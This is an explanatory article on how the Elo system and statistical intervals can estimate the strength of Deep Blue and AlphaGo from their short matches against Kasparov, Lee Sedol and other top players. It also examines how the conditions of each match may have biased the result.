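# Estimating machine strength from a handful of games against top humans

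## How Elo ratings work and which matches are at issue

Elo ratings measure the strength of players at chess, Go and other two-player games. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the system for American chess around 1960, and FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted it in 1970. A rating changes a little after every rated game, so a grandmaster's rating normally reflects hundreds of games against many different opponents.

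Each of the best-known claims about machines rests on far fewer games, about as many as an amateur plays in one weekend tournament. In an exhibition match, a short and specially arranged series, a program plays one chosen human, and if the program wins, people tend to conclude that machines have passed the best human player. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue played six games against Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company Google DeepMind, played five against Lee Sedol in 2016. These matches are the usual evidence for when machines overtook people at chess and Go.

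### The Elo formula

The Elo system computes a player's expected score from the difference between the two players' ratings, called the Elo difference (D). The expected score is the average number of points the player should take per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Elo difference D | Expected score per game | Expected points from six games |
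|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 4.6 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 5.5 |

When D = 0, the two players have equal expected scores. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. The formula does not distinguish wins from draws, so a player who wins 76 of 100 games and loses 24 has the same score as one who wins 52 and draws 48. Draws are common in top-level chess but rare in Go, where the second player usually receives compensation that includes half a point.

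After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that FIDE sets at 10 for top players. If FIDE had rated the 1997 match and given Deep Blue the same rating as Kasparov, his expected score over the six games would have been 3 points. He scored 2.5, so his rating would have fallen by only five points.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess-playing language models, points out that Elo treats a rating based on three games the same as one based on three thousand. Glicko-2, a newer system, gives each player's rating a measure of uncertainty. Anyone who wants an error range for an exhibition match has to calculate it separately.

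Ratings are also relative to a pool of players who are linked by games, either directly or through common opponents. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 500 points to everybody would change no prediction. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, gives the example of a 2400 player facing a 2200 player, who has the same expected score as an 1800 player facing a 1600 player. Ratings from separate pools therefore cannot be compared. A chart that Google DeepMind (2017) published puts the AlphaGo version that played Lee Sedol at about 3700, which is roughly 900 points above Kasparov's chess rating at the time of the Deep Blue matches, but this gap does not measure a difference in strength.

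A program joins the human pool only by playing humans already in it. If it plays just one, its place on the scale depends entirely on that person's rating.

### Kasparov's rating at the two matches

Published ratings for Kasparov differ, mostly because FIDE issued a new list every January and July and writers pick different ones. The list in force for the first Deep Blue match, in February 1996, rated him at 2775, which tied him for the highest rating. According to *kramnik tops in fide ratings* (1996), a newspaper chess column, the 20-year-old Vladimir Kramnik had the same rating, and FIDE placed him first because he had played 42 games in the period to Kasparov's 19.

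Kasparov's official rating at the May 1997 rematch was 2795, the January figure that Crowther (1997) printed beside the new July one in *THE WEEK IN CHESS 137*. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, give 2820, which became official only with the July list. The higher figure is arguably the better guide to his form that May, since Crowther credits the rise to his results at Las Palmas and Linares, both of which he finished before the rematch. The choice matters little, because 25 points move an even expected score from 0.50 to about 0.54, or a fifth of a point over six games.

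FIDE's rating lists were also imprecise. FIDE rounded ratings to the nearest five points until 1999, and according to OlimpBase, an archive of the historical lists, officials compiled them by hand for many years and made many mistakes. The July 1997 list omitted at least two tournaments, and grandmaster Alexei Shirov estimated that one of those omissions left his rating ten points too low.

### The matches

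| Date | Place | Program | Human opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | Philadelphia | Deep Blue, 1996 version | Garry Kasparov, world champion, FIDE rating 2775 (joint highest) | 4–2 to Kasparov |
| 3–11 May 1997 | New York | Deep Blue, 1997 version | Garry Kasparov, world champion, FIDE rating 2795 (highest) | 3.5–2.5 to Deep Blue |
| October 2015 | London | AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, professional and three-time European champion | 5–0 to AlphaGo |
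| 9–15 March 2016 | Seoul | AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 4–1 to AlphaGo |
| December 2016 – January 2017 | Online | AlphaGo Master | Leading professionals, Ke Jie among them | 60–0 to AlphaGo |
| May 2017 | Wuzhen, China | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, world number one | 3–0 to AlphaGo |

Kasparov scored 6.5 points out of 12 over the two chess matches, slightly more than half, but the matches are hard to treat as one result because he played a different version of Deep Blue in each. The 1996 version examined about 100 million moves a second, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a July 1997 article in BYTE, and IBM put its successor at about 200 million positions a second. IBM had also hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full-time on the program's chess knowledge. The company could now adjust the evaluation software between games, so even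 the 1997 version may have been more than one program.

The AlphaGo rows are even further apart. Google DeepMind's chart puts AlphaGo Fan at about 3100, AlphaGo Lee at 3700 and AlphaGo Master at 4800. If those figures are roughly right, the sixty online wins are evidence about Master but very little evidence about the program Lee Sedol faced ten months earlier. This is one reason people who agree on every result in the table can still propose different crossing dates.

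Chess had two rival world titles in the mid-1990s, and Kasparov held the one outside FIDE, although hardly anyone doubted that he was the strongest player. Go has several international titles and no single world championship. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Google's running account of the Seoul match, describes Lee as the top player of the past decade. That is a judgement on ten years of results, which is a weaker claim than that he was the strongest player in March 2016.

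### How the programs chose their moves

Deep Blue searched through the available moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on as far as time allowed. It scored the position at the end of each line with an evaluation function, a formula that its developers built by hand and then tuned. It then played the move that led to the best score, assuming its opponent would also find the best replies. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of its builders, also credit search extensions, which follow selected lines deeper than the rest, and a database of grandmaster games.

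AlphaGo also searched, but it used neural networks to guide the search. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs become accurate. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds. The policy network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, so the search can concentrate on a few candidates. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, then trained it further by having the program play itself. It trained the value network to predict the winners of such self-play games.

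During a game, AlphaGo repeatedly followed promising moves to a new position, estimated that position's value with the network and a quick simulated finish to the game, and used the estimate to update its evaluation of the moves that led there. The number of positions a Go program examines in this way before a move is its number of visits, a measure of how much it searches. AlphaGo needed orders of magnitude fewer than Deep Blue, according to Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, in the association's *Computer beats Go professional in a five game whitewash* (2016). Much of AlphaGo's strength came from its networks. Silver and colleagues report that, without search, the networks played about as well as the best existing programs that simulated thousands of random games.

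Both programs could search more with faster hardware or more time, and more search generally makes them play better. A match result therefore applies to a program running on a particular machine at a particular time limit.

### Why exhibition matches are short

The first limit on the length of a match is the human player. Kasparov had 21 rated games on the July 1997 list, covering about half a year, and a similar 19 on the January 1996 list. At that rate, a hundred-game match would have taken him two and a half years. Top-level games are also exhausting. Crowther mentions that many of the players at Las Palmas in 1996 had complained of tiredness, at a time when seven-hour sessions had become close to standard. In Seoul, Google expected each game to last four to five hours, and Lee used up his two hours of main time and went into overtime in four of the five games. When Kasparov demanded a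 longer rematch in 1997, he asked for only ten games, with one every second day.

Money also discourages longer matches. The prize fund was $500,000 in 1996 and $1.1 million in 1997. The 1997 fund comes to more than $180,000 a game, before the costs of the venue, the staff and the machine. Google put up $1 million for Seoul. Sponsors pay such sums for the publicity. Schaeffer and Plaat report IBM's own estimates of its free publicity as over $250 million from the match it lost and $500 million from the match it won. Researchers would learn a good deal from more games, but a sponsor that has just won already has its publicity and would risk a defeat.

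The developer can act on that incentive because it controls the program. IBM prepared Deep Blue largely in secret, though a smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, toured and played many exhibition games. After the win, IBM declined the rematch and retired the machine, and Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* records that Deep Blue never competed again. DeepMind played Fan Hui in October 2015 but did not announce the result until 27 January 2016. A human champion cannot limit his opponents as easily, because he has to keep entering tournaments, and his rating keeps changing.

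### What people claimed afterwards

IBM's central claim about the 1997 match is narrow. *Deep Blue*, a page of IBM's company history, calls the machine the first computer system to defeat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament time limits. Kasparov contested the conditions of the match, but that does not change the score. The same page calls the 3.5–2.5 result a "resounding victory", which is a strong description of a one-point margin.

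The press had presented the match as a test of human dominance in intelligence; Newsweek's cover story was "The Brain's Last Stand". Specialists were more reserved. The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat congratulated the Deep Blue team on winning the holy grail of their field, but answered "No, at least not yet" when they asked whether the machine was now better than the best human. They thought that Kasparov had played the better chess and failed to convert his chances. They also objected that IBM had bought its way to a match with the champion without first beating the other leading grandmasters, and suggested that Anatoly Karpov's positional style might have given Deep Blue trouble. Their claim that Kasparov played better depends on expert judgement of the moves, but a rating statistician would also object to the lack of other opponents, because games against one player connect Deep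 Blue only weakly to the rating pool.

After the Lee Sedol match in Seoul, Google announced that artificial intelligence had reached a major milestone a decade earlier than many had predicted. Diamond, writing between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches, recalled that the best earlier programs had been weaker than top amateurs and that he too had still expected to wait at least five to ten years.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017 by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, used stronger wording. It called AlphaGo the first program to defeat a world champion at Go and, in the body of the paper, the first to achieve superhuman performance. One match can establish that a program defeated a champion, but superhuman performance is a claim about expected scores against the best players. By the time the paper appeared, AlphaGo Master had won 63 games in a row against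 professionals, which strongly supports the claim for Master. The evidence for AlphaGo Lee was the five games in Seoul, one of which it lost.

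## Turning a match score into a rating with an error range

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in their 1997 match, and that result has no error range. But the weaker player often wins a short match, so the score gives only a probability that Deep Blue was stronger and a very rough estimate of the gap in strength between them.

### The performance rating

The estimate of the gap starts from the score fraction s, which is points scored divided by games played. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating difference at which s would be the expected score:

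D = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s))

Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one, so s = 3.5/6 = 0.583 and D = 400 × log10(1.4) = +58. AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, so s = 0.8 and D = 400 × log10(4) = +241.

Adding D to the opponent's rating gives the performance rating, which is the rating at which a player's expected score would equal their actual score. Kasparov was rated 2795, so Deep Blue's performance rating was 2853. For a tournament, the same formula uses the average rating of all the opponents (*Ranking Participants in Tournaments by means of Rating Functions*).

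Ismail (2023) proves in *Performance rating in chess, tennis, and other contexts* that, for any score short of a clean sweep, the performance rating is also the rating that makes the actual score most probable. Even at that rating, the actual score can be less likely than not. If AlphaGo's true expected score against Lee had been exactly 0.8, it would have finished 4–1 in only 41% of five-game matches.

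A single game can move the estimate a long way. The 1997 match was level at 2.5–2.5 before the last game, according to the game records on the Chessprogramming wiki. A draw would have put Deep Blue's performance rating exactly at Kasparov's rating, and a loss 58 points below it.

Other details of the calculation matter much less. FIDE (2023) converts scores with a printed table that follows a slightly different curve from the formula but gives nearly the same results for moderate scores, such as +57 for 0.58 and +240 for 0.80. They differ more at the extremes, where a score of 0.99 gives 677 in the table and 798 by the formula. White's advantage of moving first is worth about 35 points, according to *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. Kasparov and Deep Blue each had White three times, so this advantage cancels out, and even a player with White in three games out of five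 would gain only about 7 points on average.

### An error range for Deep Blue

A 95% interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in at least about 95% of repetitions. To find one for Deep Blue, start with how much the result of a single game varies. If d is the fraction of games drawn,

variance per game = s(1 − s) − d/4

For Deep Blue, the per-game variance is 0.243 − 0.125 = 0.118. The d/4 is subtracted because a draw is close to the average score of two evenly matched players, while a win or a loss is about half a point away. The three draws roughly halved the variance, so the range for the score is about 30% narrower than it would be for the same score fraction without draws.

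The standard error of the score fraction is the square root of the variance divided by the number of games, √(0.118/6) = 0.140. The usual normal approximation gives a range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 0.308 to 0.858. Converting both ends with the Elo formula gives an interval from −140 to +313 around the estimate of +58. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because equal steps in score correspond to larger and larger steps in Elo as the score approaches 1.

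On the FIDE scale the interval runs from about 2655 to 3108. Regan writes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that players call anyone rated 2600 or above a strong grandmaster, and that the highest rating a human had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in May 2014. So the six games are compatible with a machine well below Kasparov or one more than 200 points above Carlsen's peak.

The calculation assumes that the games are independent and have the same expected score, which would be false if either side learned between games. Even if the assumption holds, the normal approximation is poor for six games, because it estimates the variance from those six results, which can easily vary less than they should. In the extreme case of six straight draws, the estimated variance is zero, so the players are rated exactly equal with no error. With more ordinary results, the method can also wrongly rule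 out that the players are equal. If two equal players draw half their games on average, this would happen in about 12% of their six-game matches, rather than the intended 5%.

There are two easy ways to do better. One is to use Student's t distribution, which widens the interval to allow for a variance estimated from few results. In the same example, it would wrongly exclude parity in about 4% of matches. The other is to treat each game as two tosses of a weighted coin, each worth half a point, and use an exact method for coin tosses. A score of 3.5 from six games then becomes seven heads in twelve tosses. Ismail doubles the points and the games in the same way when a score includes half a point. For equal players, the coin model assumes a draw rate of 50%, which happens to be the rate in the match between Deep Blue and Kasparov.

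| Method | 95% interval for Deep Blue 1997, Elo relative to Kasparov |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −140 to +313 |
| Student's t | −254 to +662 |
| Exact, two half-point tosses per game | −167 to +299 |

The upper end depends heavily on the method, and nobody should quote it to the nearest ten points. All three intervals include zero comfortably.

### An exact interval for AlphaGo

The normal approximation fails for AlphaGo's 4–1 result because it puts the upper end of the range for the expected score at 1.15 points per game, above the maximum of 1.

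Go games almost never end in draws, so the binomial distribution gives the exact probability of every possible score for any assumed chance p of winning a game. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses these probabilities directly. Its lower end is the value of p at which AlphaGo would score 4–1 or better only 2.5% of the time:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.284

Its upper end is the value at which AlphaGo would score 4–1 or worse only 2.5% of the time:

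1 − p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.995

In Elo terms these are −161 and +918, so the estimate of +241 has a range more than a thousand points wide. Lee would win about seven games in ten at the bottom of that range and one in two hundred at the top.

The method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true value of p, and in very short matches it covers rather more. No result in Seoul, not even 5–0, could have excluded parity at this standard. If two players are equal, a named player wins 5–0 once in 32 matches, or 3.1% of the time, which is above the 2.5% cut-off. The shortest match without draws that can exclude parity is six games, and the winner has to take all six.

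Error ranges are also easy to misread. The 95% or 99.7% attached to a confidence interval is how often the method produces a range containing the true value over many matches, not the probability that one particular range contains it. ChessBase's *Statistics display computer chess* (2023), a help page for chess software, confuses the two. It shows a rating gain of +32 with a range from −94 to +279 and tells users that the true value lies in that range with 99.7% probability. The probability that a particular program is stronger than a particular person also depends on what we knew before they played.

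### The probability that the program was stronger

Two different numbers are in use here, and people regularly mistake one for the other.

If AlphaGo and Lee were equal, all 32 possible sequences of results in five games would be equally likely. AlphaGo scores 4–1 in five of them and 5–0 in one, so it would do at least as well as its actual 4–1 in 6/32 of matches, or 19%. Statisticians call this a p-value. The corresponding figure for Deep Blue is 39%, if equal players draw half their games. Neither result would be very surprising between equal players.

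The p-value is the probability of a score at least this extreme if the two players were equally strong. Most readers want the reverse, the probability that AlphaGo was stronger given the score. Calculating it requires a prior, which states how plausible each possible expected score p was before the match. A uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and gives a probability of 57/64, or 89%, that AlphaGo was stronger.

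Chess programmers call this probability the likelihood of superiority. In the forum discussion *Likelihood of superiority*, the Go programmer Coulom gives a way to compute it without calculus. He found that the value for a given number of wins and losses is the average of the value with one win fewer and the value with one loss fewer. At 0–0 the value is 1/2. Working upwards gives 13/16 for 3–1 and 31/32 for 4–0, which average to 57/64 for 4–1. For Deep Blue's two wins and one loss, the method gives 11/16, or 69%.

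That last calculation leaves out the draws. Coulom proves that, with a uniform prior, draws don't change the probability that one player is stronger, because each draw brings the estimated ratings closer together but also narrows the error range, and the two effects cancel. The cancellation is only approximate when White's advantage is included, because a draw with Black is then slight evidence of greater strength. In Deep Blue's match, the probability that Deep Blue was stronger is 69% however many draws are added, but the estimated rating difference changes considerably. Two wins and one loss give an estimate of +120 with no draws, +58 with the actual three, and +11 with thirty.

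The first version of Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics* confuses the two numbers. It describes the likelihood of superiority as a p-value, then says that the match result gives the probability that the players are equal, which no match result can give by itself. The confusion is understandable because the arithmetic is so similar. The probability that AlphaGo was the weaker player is 7/64, and the p-value is also 7/64 if one counts only half the chance of scoring exactly 4–1. This agreement depends on the uniform prior.

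If a new coin from the bank lands heads four times out of five, the p-value is again 6/32, and a uniform prior again gives an 89% probability that the coin favours heads. Nobody would believe the 89% figure, because we already know that ordinary coins are very close to fair. We also knew something about AlphaGo before March 2016, but people disagreed about what that knowledge implied.

A convenient way to express an informative prior is to add the results of imaginary earlier games to the real results before using Coulom's recursion.

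| Imaginary earlier record, AlphaGo–Lee | Probability that AlphaGo was stronger, before Seoul | After the real 4–1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform prior) | 50% | 89% |
| 5–5 | 50% | 77% |
| 1–4 | 11% | 50% |
| 3–1 | 81% | 95% |

Someone who thought beforehand that the two were probably close would end up at 77%. A sceptic whose prior view was equivalent to having seen AlphaGo lose 4–1 would end up undecided, which seems reasonable. The score moved everyone in the same direction, but the match was far too short to make them agree.

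The main advantage of the p-value is that it doesn't depend on a prior, so it is 6/32 in every row of the table. Two people who disagree about AlphaGo can still agree on how often an equally strong player would have scored 4–1 or better. To calculate the probability that AlphaGo was stronger, they also need a prior, and a writer who quotes 89% should mention that it assumes a uniform prior.

The uniform prior isn't neutral, either. Spreading belief evenly over expected scores concentrates it around equal Elo ratings, with a 50% chance that the players are within 191 points of each other. This still affects the estimate after five games. With this prior, 95% of the probability for AlphaGo's lead over Lee lies between about −100 and +540 points, while the exact interval extends to +918. The 89% is the probability that AlphaGo was stronger by any amount. On the same prior, the probability that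 it was at least 200 points stronger is only 44%.

Rating bodies routinely build priors into their formulas. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) describes how the American federation counts a player's existing rating as a number of extra games. For a newcomer with a few ordinary results, the formula adds that many draws against an imaginary opponent with the player's own previous rating. For an established player rated above 2355, the old rating can count for as many as 50 games. At that weight, a player who beat an equally rated opponent 4–1 would gain about 22 points, although the performance formula puts the same result at +241. The heavy weight reflects the federation's confidence that the player's strength hasn't changed much since last month. That confidence is reasonable for a grandmaster with hundreds of games, but it can't simply be extended to a program that its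 developers have rebuilt since its last public appearance.

### Perfect scores

FIDE's rules contain a provision that would have changed the AlphaGo result. FIDE does not normally rate games played after one side has already won the match. AlphaGo won the first three games in Seoul, so a rating officer who applied the rule to Go would strike out the last two, including the one that Lee won, and be left with 3–0. (FIDE can waive the rule on request. It also refuses to rate any match in which one player is unrated, so under its present rules a program without a rating would get nothing from a match against a champion anyway.)

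For a score of 3–0, s = 1, so the denominator of s/(1 − s) is zero and D is infinite. Under the model, a higher rating for the program always makes a clean sweep more probable, so no finite rating fits the result best.

AlphaGo's record contains three sweeps: 5–0 against Fan Hui, 60–0 online and 3–0 against Ke Jie. Regan remarks that in practice people patch the formula to handle sweeps, and the patches differ widely. The New Zealand federation (NZCF, 2024) is the most candid and puts an asterisk where the number would go. FIDE also calls the difference indeterminate but "notionally" enters 800 points. A calculator on the US Chess website puts the winner 400 points above the highest-rated opponent.

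FIDE's *PO and TB Regulations Table of Changes* gives a second convention, which defines a tournament performance as the lowest whole-number rating at which the expected score would reach the actual score. Because FIDE's table rounds the expected score up to 1.00 once the gap exceeds 735 points, a sweep against a single opponent gives a rating 736 points above the opponent's under this convention and 800 points above under the first.

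These fixed numbers don't depend on the length of the winning run, so one win earns the same +800 as sixty. The English federation (ECF) avoids this by adding one dummy draw to every player's results, so nobody has a perfect score and longer runs earn more. The dummy opponent's rating can matter, though, since the federation sets it at 2500 for a grandmaster but only 1800 for an adult with no title. The ECF also labels any rating from fewer than ten games "partial". FIDE guards against flukes more bluntly, by giving each newcomer two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 and capping a first rating at 2200 however good the results.

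Ismail's alternative is to pick the rating at which the player would have a 75% chance of making the perfect score. For n straight wins this means solving pⁿ = 0.75, which puts the player 399 points above the opponents after three wins and 491 after five. The method treats every winning run consistently, but the 75% is arbitrary, as Ismail acknowledges by discussing other thresholds. For a player who loses both of two games against opponents rated 2700, his table gives a rating of 2376 and his text gives 2547. The figure in the text is what a 50% threshold would produce, so lowering the threshold from 75% to 50% changes this player's rating by about 170 points.

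A lower bound is more useful than any of these for a claim about machines overtaking humans. The Clopper–Pearson method finds this bound by solving the same equation with 0.025 in place of 0.75. The result is the strength of the weakest program that could plausibly have produced the sweep. There is no upper bound, because a perfect score doesn't limit how strong the winner could be.

| Elo relative to the opposition | 3–0, Master against Ke Jie | 5–0, AlphaGo Fan against Fan Hui | 60–0, Master online |
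|---|---|---|---|
| FIDE, notional value | +800 | +800 | +800 |
| US Chess calculator | +400 | +400 | +400 |
| ECF, with one dummy draw | about +330 | +401 | +677 |
| Ismail, 75% threshold | +399 | +491 | +927 |
| Lower end of the exact 95% interval | −154 | −15 | +479 |

The table treats all the opponents in a column, including the dummy one, as equal in strength. The 3–0 result against the world number one proved very little on its own, though the first four rows could suggest otherwise, because an equal player would sweep three games one time in eight. Sixty wins in a row are much stronger evidence. Even the lower bound of +479 corresponds to an expected score of 0.94, and an equal player would have a chance of about one in 10¹⁸ of winning all sixty. Sampling error cannot explain that result, so any error in the inference must come from the conditions or the opposition.

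AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui is borderline evidence that it was the stronger player. The interval in the table allows a 2.5% error at each end. Some statisticians would object that a sweep has no meaningful upper limit, and would put the whole 5% at the lower end. That raises the lower bound for five wins from −15 to +34, which would suggest that AlphaGo was stronger. Either convention is defensible, but it has to be chosen before seeing the score. Because the sign of the lower bound depends on this choice, it would be unwise to rest any claim on the result.

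### How many games would be enough

When two players are close in strength and never draw, the half-width of the 95% interval is about 681/√n Elo points for n games. This is 1.96 standard errors of the score, or 0.98/√n, multiplied by the slope of the Elo formula at parity, which is about 695 points per unit of score. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many games. If the players draw half their games, the half-width falls to about 482/√n, and the same precision takes half as many games.

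| Half-width wanted, near parity | Games needed without draws | Games needed with half drawn |
|---|---|---|
| ±100 Elo | 46 | 23 |
| ±50 Elo | 185 | 93 |
| ±20 Elo | 1,160 | 580 |
| ±10 Elo | 4,640 | 2,320 |
| ±5 Elo | 18,500 | 9,300 |

One-sided matches need more games for the same precision, because the rating difference changes more steeply with the score. For a program that scores 90% without draws over n games, the half-width of the error range is about 1135/√n rating points, so reaching ±50 takes about 515 games.

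Deep Blue and Kasparov drew half their games. At that draw rate, measuring the rating gap between them to within 50 points would have taken about 93 games. If Deep Blue really was 58 points stronger and the draw rate stayed the same, a match of about 68 games would have had an even chance of producing an interval that excluded zero.

Computers can play each other continuously, so people who test chess programs can use many more games. In October 2016, according to Chess Programming Wiki, Andreas Strangmüller measured how much the program Komodo 9.3 gained from twice as much thinking time. He ran eight matches of 3,000 games each, at increasingly long time limits. Doubling the time added 144 Elo points at the fastest setting and 51 at the slowest, while the share of draws rose from 49% to 77%.

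The slowest of Strangmüller's matches gives an estimate of +51 points, close to Deep Blue's +58 in 1997. By the method used above, the 95% interval for Strangmüller's match runs from about +45 to +57, while Deep Blue's runs from −140 to +313.

The true error in such a test may be smaller still. Testers usually play each opening position twice, with colours reversed, and the two results tend to be related. According to the wiki, formulas that treat the games as independent can greatly overstate the variance. Testers correct for this by counting the combined score of each pair, which has five possible values from 0 to 2. This correction doesn't apply to a six-game match in which the players choose their own openings, because the games aren't paired.

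Developers often need to know only whether a new version is better than the old one, so they can stop a match early. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. They choose two candidate values for the Elo difference in advance, such as 0 and +5. After each game they compute how many times more probable the results so far are under one value than under the other, and they stop when the natural logarithm of this ratio reaches a preset limit. If they accept a 5% chance of error in each direction, the limits are ±2.94, which means the results are 19 times more probable under one value than under the other. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for chess programmers, recommends −5 and 0 as the two values when checking that a change has not weakened a strong program. It also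 warns that the test does not measure the exact difference between the versions.

We can apply the same test to the exhibition matches, but cautiously, because nobody fixed the hypotheses beforehand. AlphaGo's 4–1 is about 2.6 times more probable if it was 241 points stronger than Lee than if the two were equal. Deep Blue's result is only 1.2 times more probable at +58 than at parity, even though +58 fits the result best. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.18, well short of the limit of 2.94. If Deep Blue and Kasparov had kept playing with the same proportions of wins, draws and losses, they would have reached the limit after about a hundred games. The 95% interval would then have run from +11 to +108, so we could be fairly confident that the machine was stronger, but not whether it was stronger by a little or by a hundred points.

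## Checking the conditions under which the match was played

The intervals in the last section allow only for luck. If the conditions of a match favoured one side, they would favour it in every repetition and shift the whole interval. Deep Blue's interval of −140 to +313 applies to matches that IBM hosted and that Kasparov entered without having seen any games by the new machine. Its strength relative to Kasparov could be different under neutral conditions.

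Some faults push the estimate in a known direction, so a reader can tell whether the program's rating is too high or too low. Others could have helped either side and only widen the range, which hardly matters in a short match. Suppose a program's results against equally rated grandmasters vary with a standard deviation of about 50 Elo points because some styles suit it better than others. Including this variation increases Deep Blue's error from about ±226 to ±247. In a 93-game match, it would increase an error of ±50 to ±110, and extra games against the same person would not remove the uncertainty due to style. With only six games, it makes sense to look first for faults that push the estimate in a known direction.

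| Condition | What to find out | Effect on the program's estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Is he the best available, and is his rating right? | An error in his rating moves the estimate by the same amount; one player's style widens the range |
| Time limits | Are they the usual ones for top-level play? | Can go either way, depending on the program |
| Hardware | Which machine did the program run on? | The estimate holds only for that machine |
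| Past games | Could each side study the other? | Too high if only the program's team could |
| Changes between games | Did one version play throughout? | Usually too high, and it describes a mixture of versions |
| Human form and stakes | Was he tired, ill or distracted? | Too high if he was below his usual form; a wider range if nobody knows |
| Games counted | Who chose the games, and who could end the series? | Too high if the developer could stop after a win |

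### What IBM changed after 1996

IBM's project manager, C.J. Tan, listed possible improvements within weeks of the 1996 defeat. According to the New York Times article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), the list included faster hardware, better openings, more grandmasters, and a way to exploit an opponent's shortage of time. The team doubled the number of chess chips. It also enlarged the evaluation function from 6,400 features to 8,000, according to *Deep Blue rediscovered* by the grandmaster Sadler (2024).

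Joel Benjamin spent his months at IBM looking for positions the machine misjudged. He noticed, for example, that it exchanged pawns too early when the exchange would open a line for a rook, so the programmers programmed it to count a rook already placed behind the pawns as an advantage. Three more grandmasters, Miguel Illescas, John Fedorowicz and Nick de Firmian, worked on its openings in the last two months.

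This makes the 1996 games a poor guide to the strength of the 1997 machine. It was not unfair, since Kasparov also had helpers, including a grandmaster and a computer adviser.

Hardware alone can make a program much stronger. The University of Alberta course notes *AlphaGo* compare AlphaGo on a single machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips to a distributed version with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. The distributed version won 77% of their games, which converts to a 210-point Elo advantage.

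### What each side could study

IBM could study Kasparov's whole career, but Kasparov had only the six games from 1996, all played by the older version of Deep Blue, and used commercial programs as a substitute for the new one. Frederic Friedel, his computer adviser, told the New York Times afterwards that the program Fritz had found about 80% of Deep Blue's moves within a minute or so and most of the rest after six or eight hours, but had never found perhaps 1% of them. Fritz was therefore a decent guide to Deep Blue's ordinary moves, but one or two exceptional moves can decide a game.

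Kasparov was partly responsible for his poor preparation. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he refused to believe Deep Blue could be much better than the commercial programs. Sadler, drawing on Kasparov's book, adds that Kasparov had given too much credit for his 1996 win to his own play and too little to the machine's mistakes. Most experts also underestimated Deep Blue. They expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, which would have put the machine 120 rating points or more below him.

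The secrecy almost certainly made Deep Blue's estimate higher than it would have been in a match where both sides could prepare normally, though nobody can say by how much. A lead of 58 Elo points corresponds to scoring half a point above even over six games, so an advantage worth half a point would account for Deep Blue's entire lead.

### The 44th move and the changes between games

Near the end of game one, in a losing position, Deep Blue made a rook move that had no apparent purpose. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, said in the radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014) that the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but a bug made it switch to a random one at the last second. The team fixed the bug before game two, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*.

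The bug didn't affect the score of game one, which Deep Blue was losing anyway. Campbell's theory is that it affected game two, because Kasparov overestimated the machine and assumed it would not allow him a draw. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's own website, reports that he put the strange move down to "superior intelligence". But his aide Mig Greengard, speaking for him in Foo's story, said that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and denied that the move influenced him. Campbell doubts that anyone will ever know. It would be a mistake to adjust the estimate for a psychological effect that the player denies.

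The repair is easier to assess, because the rules allowed it. In the reader comments under *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Albert Silver, 2015), someone signing as Joel Benjamin confirms that the team made some changes between games and points out that human players may do the same. This is a reasonable defence, but the two cases aren't quite equal, because Kasparov could change his own plans overnight while IBM could change the habits he had just spent a game learning about. If this affected the score, it probably favoured Deep Blue.

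According to the Alberta notes, Deep Zen Go's developers gave it 1.8 times as much time per move after it lost its first game to the veteran champion Cho Chikun in November 2016. It won the next game and lost the third, so its 1–2 score combines results at two time settings.

### Scoring game two as a draw

Kasparov resigned game two after Deep Blue's 45th move. By the next day, chess players on the Internet had found that he could probably have drawn by moving his queen to e3 and then giving perpetual check, a series of checks that the opponent cannot escape. His team waited until lunch to tell him.

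The draw is likely but not proven. Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, analyzed the position with a modern chess program, which lowered its estimate of Deep Blue's advantage from about two pawns to 0.4 of a pawn once its analysis included the queen move. He concluded that the move would have saved the game. The Chessprogramming wiki calls the position only "possibly drawn".

If game two had been a draw, the match would have ended 3–3. Deep Blue's performance rating would have fallen from 2853 to 2795, the same as Kasparov's rating, and the probability that it was the stronger player would have fallen from 69% to 50% on a uniform prior. The exact interval would have been −229 to +229 instead of −167 to +299.

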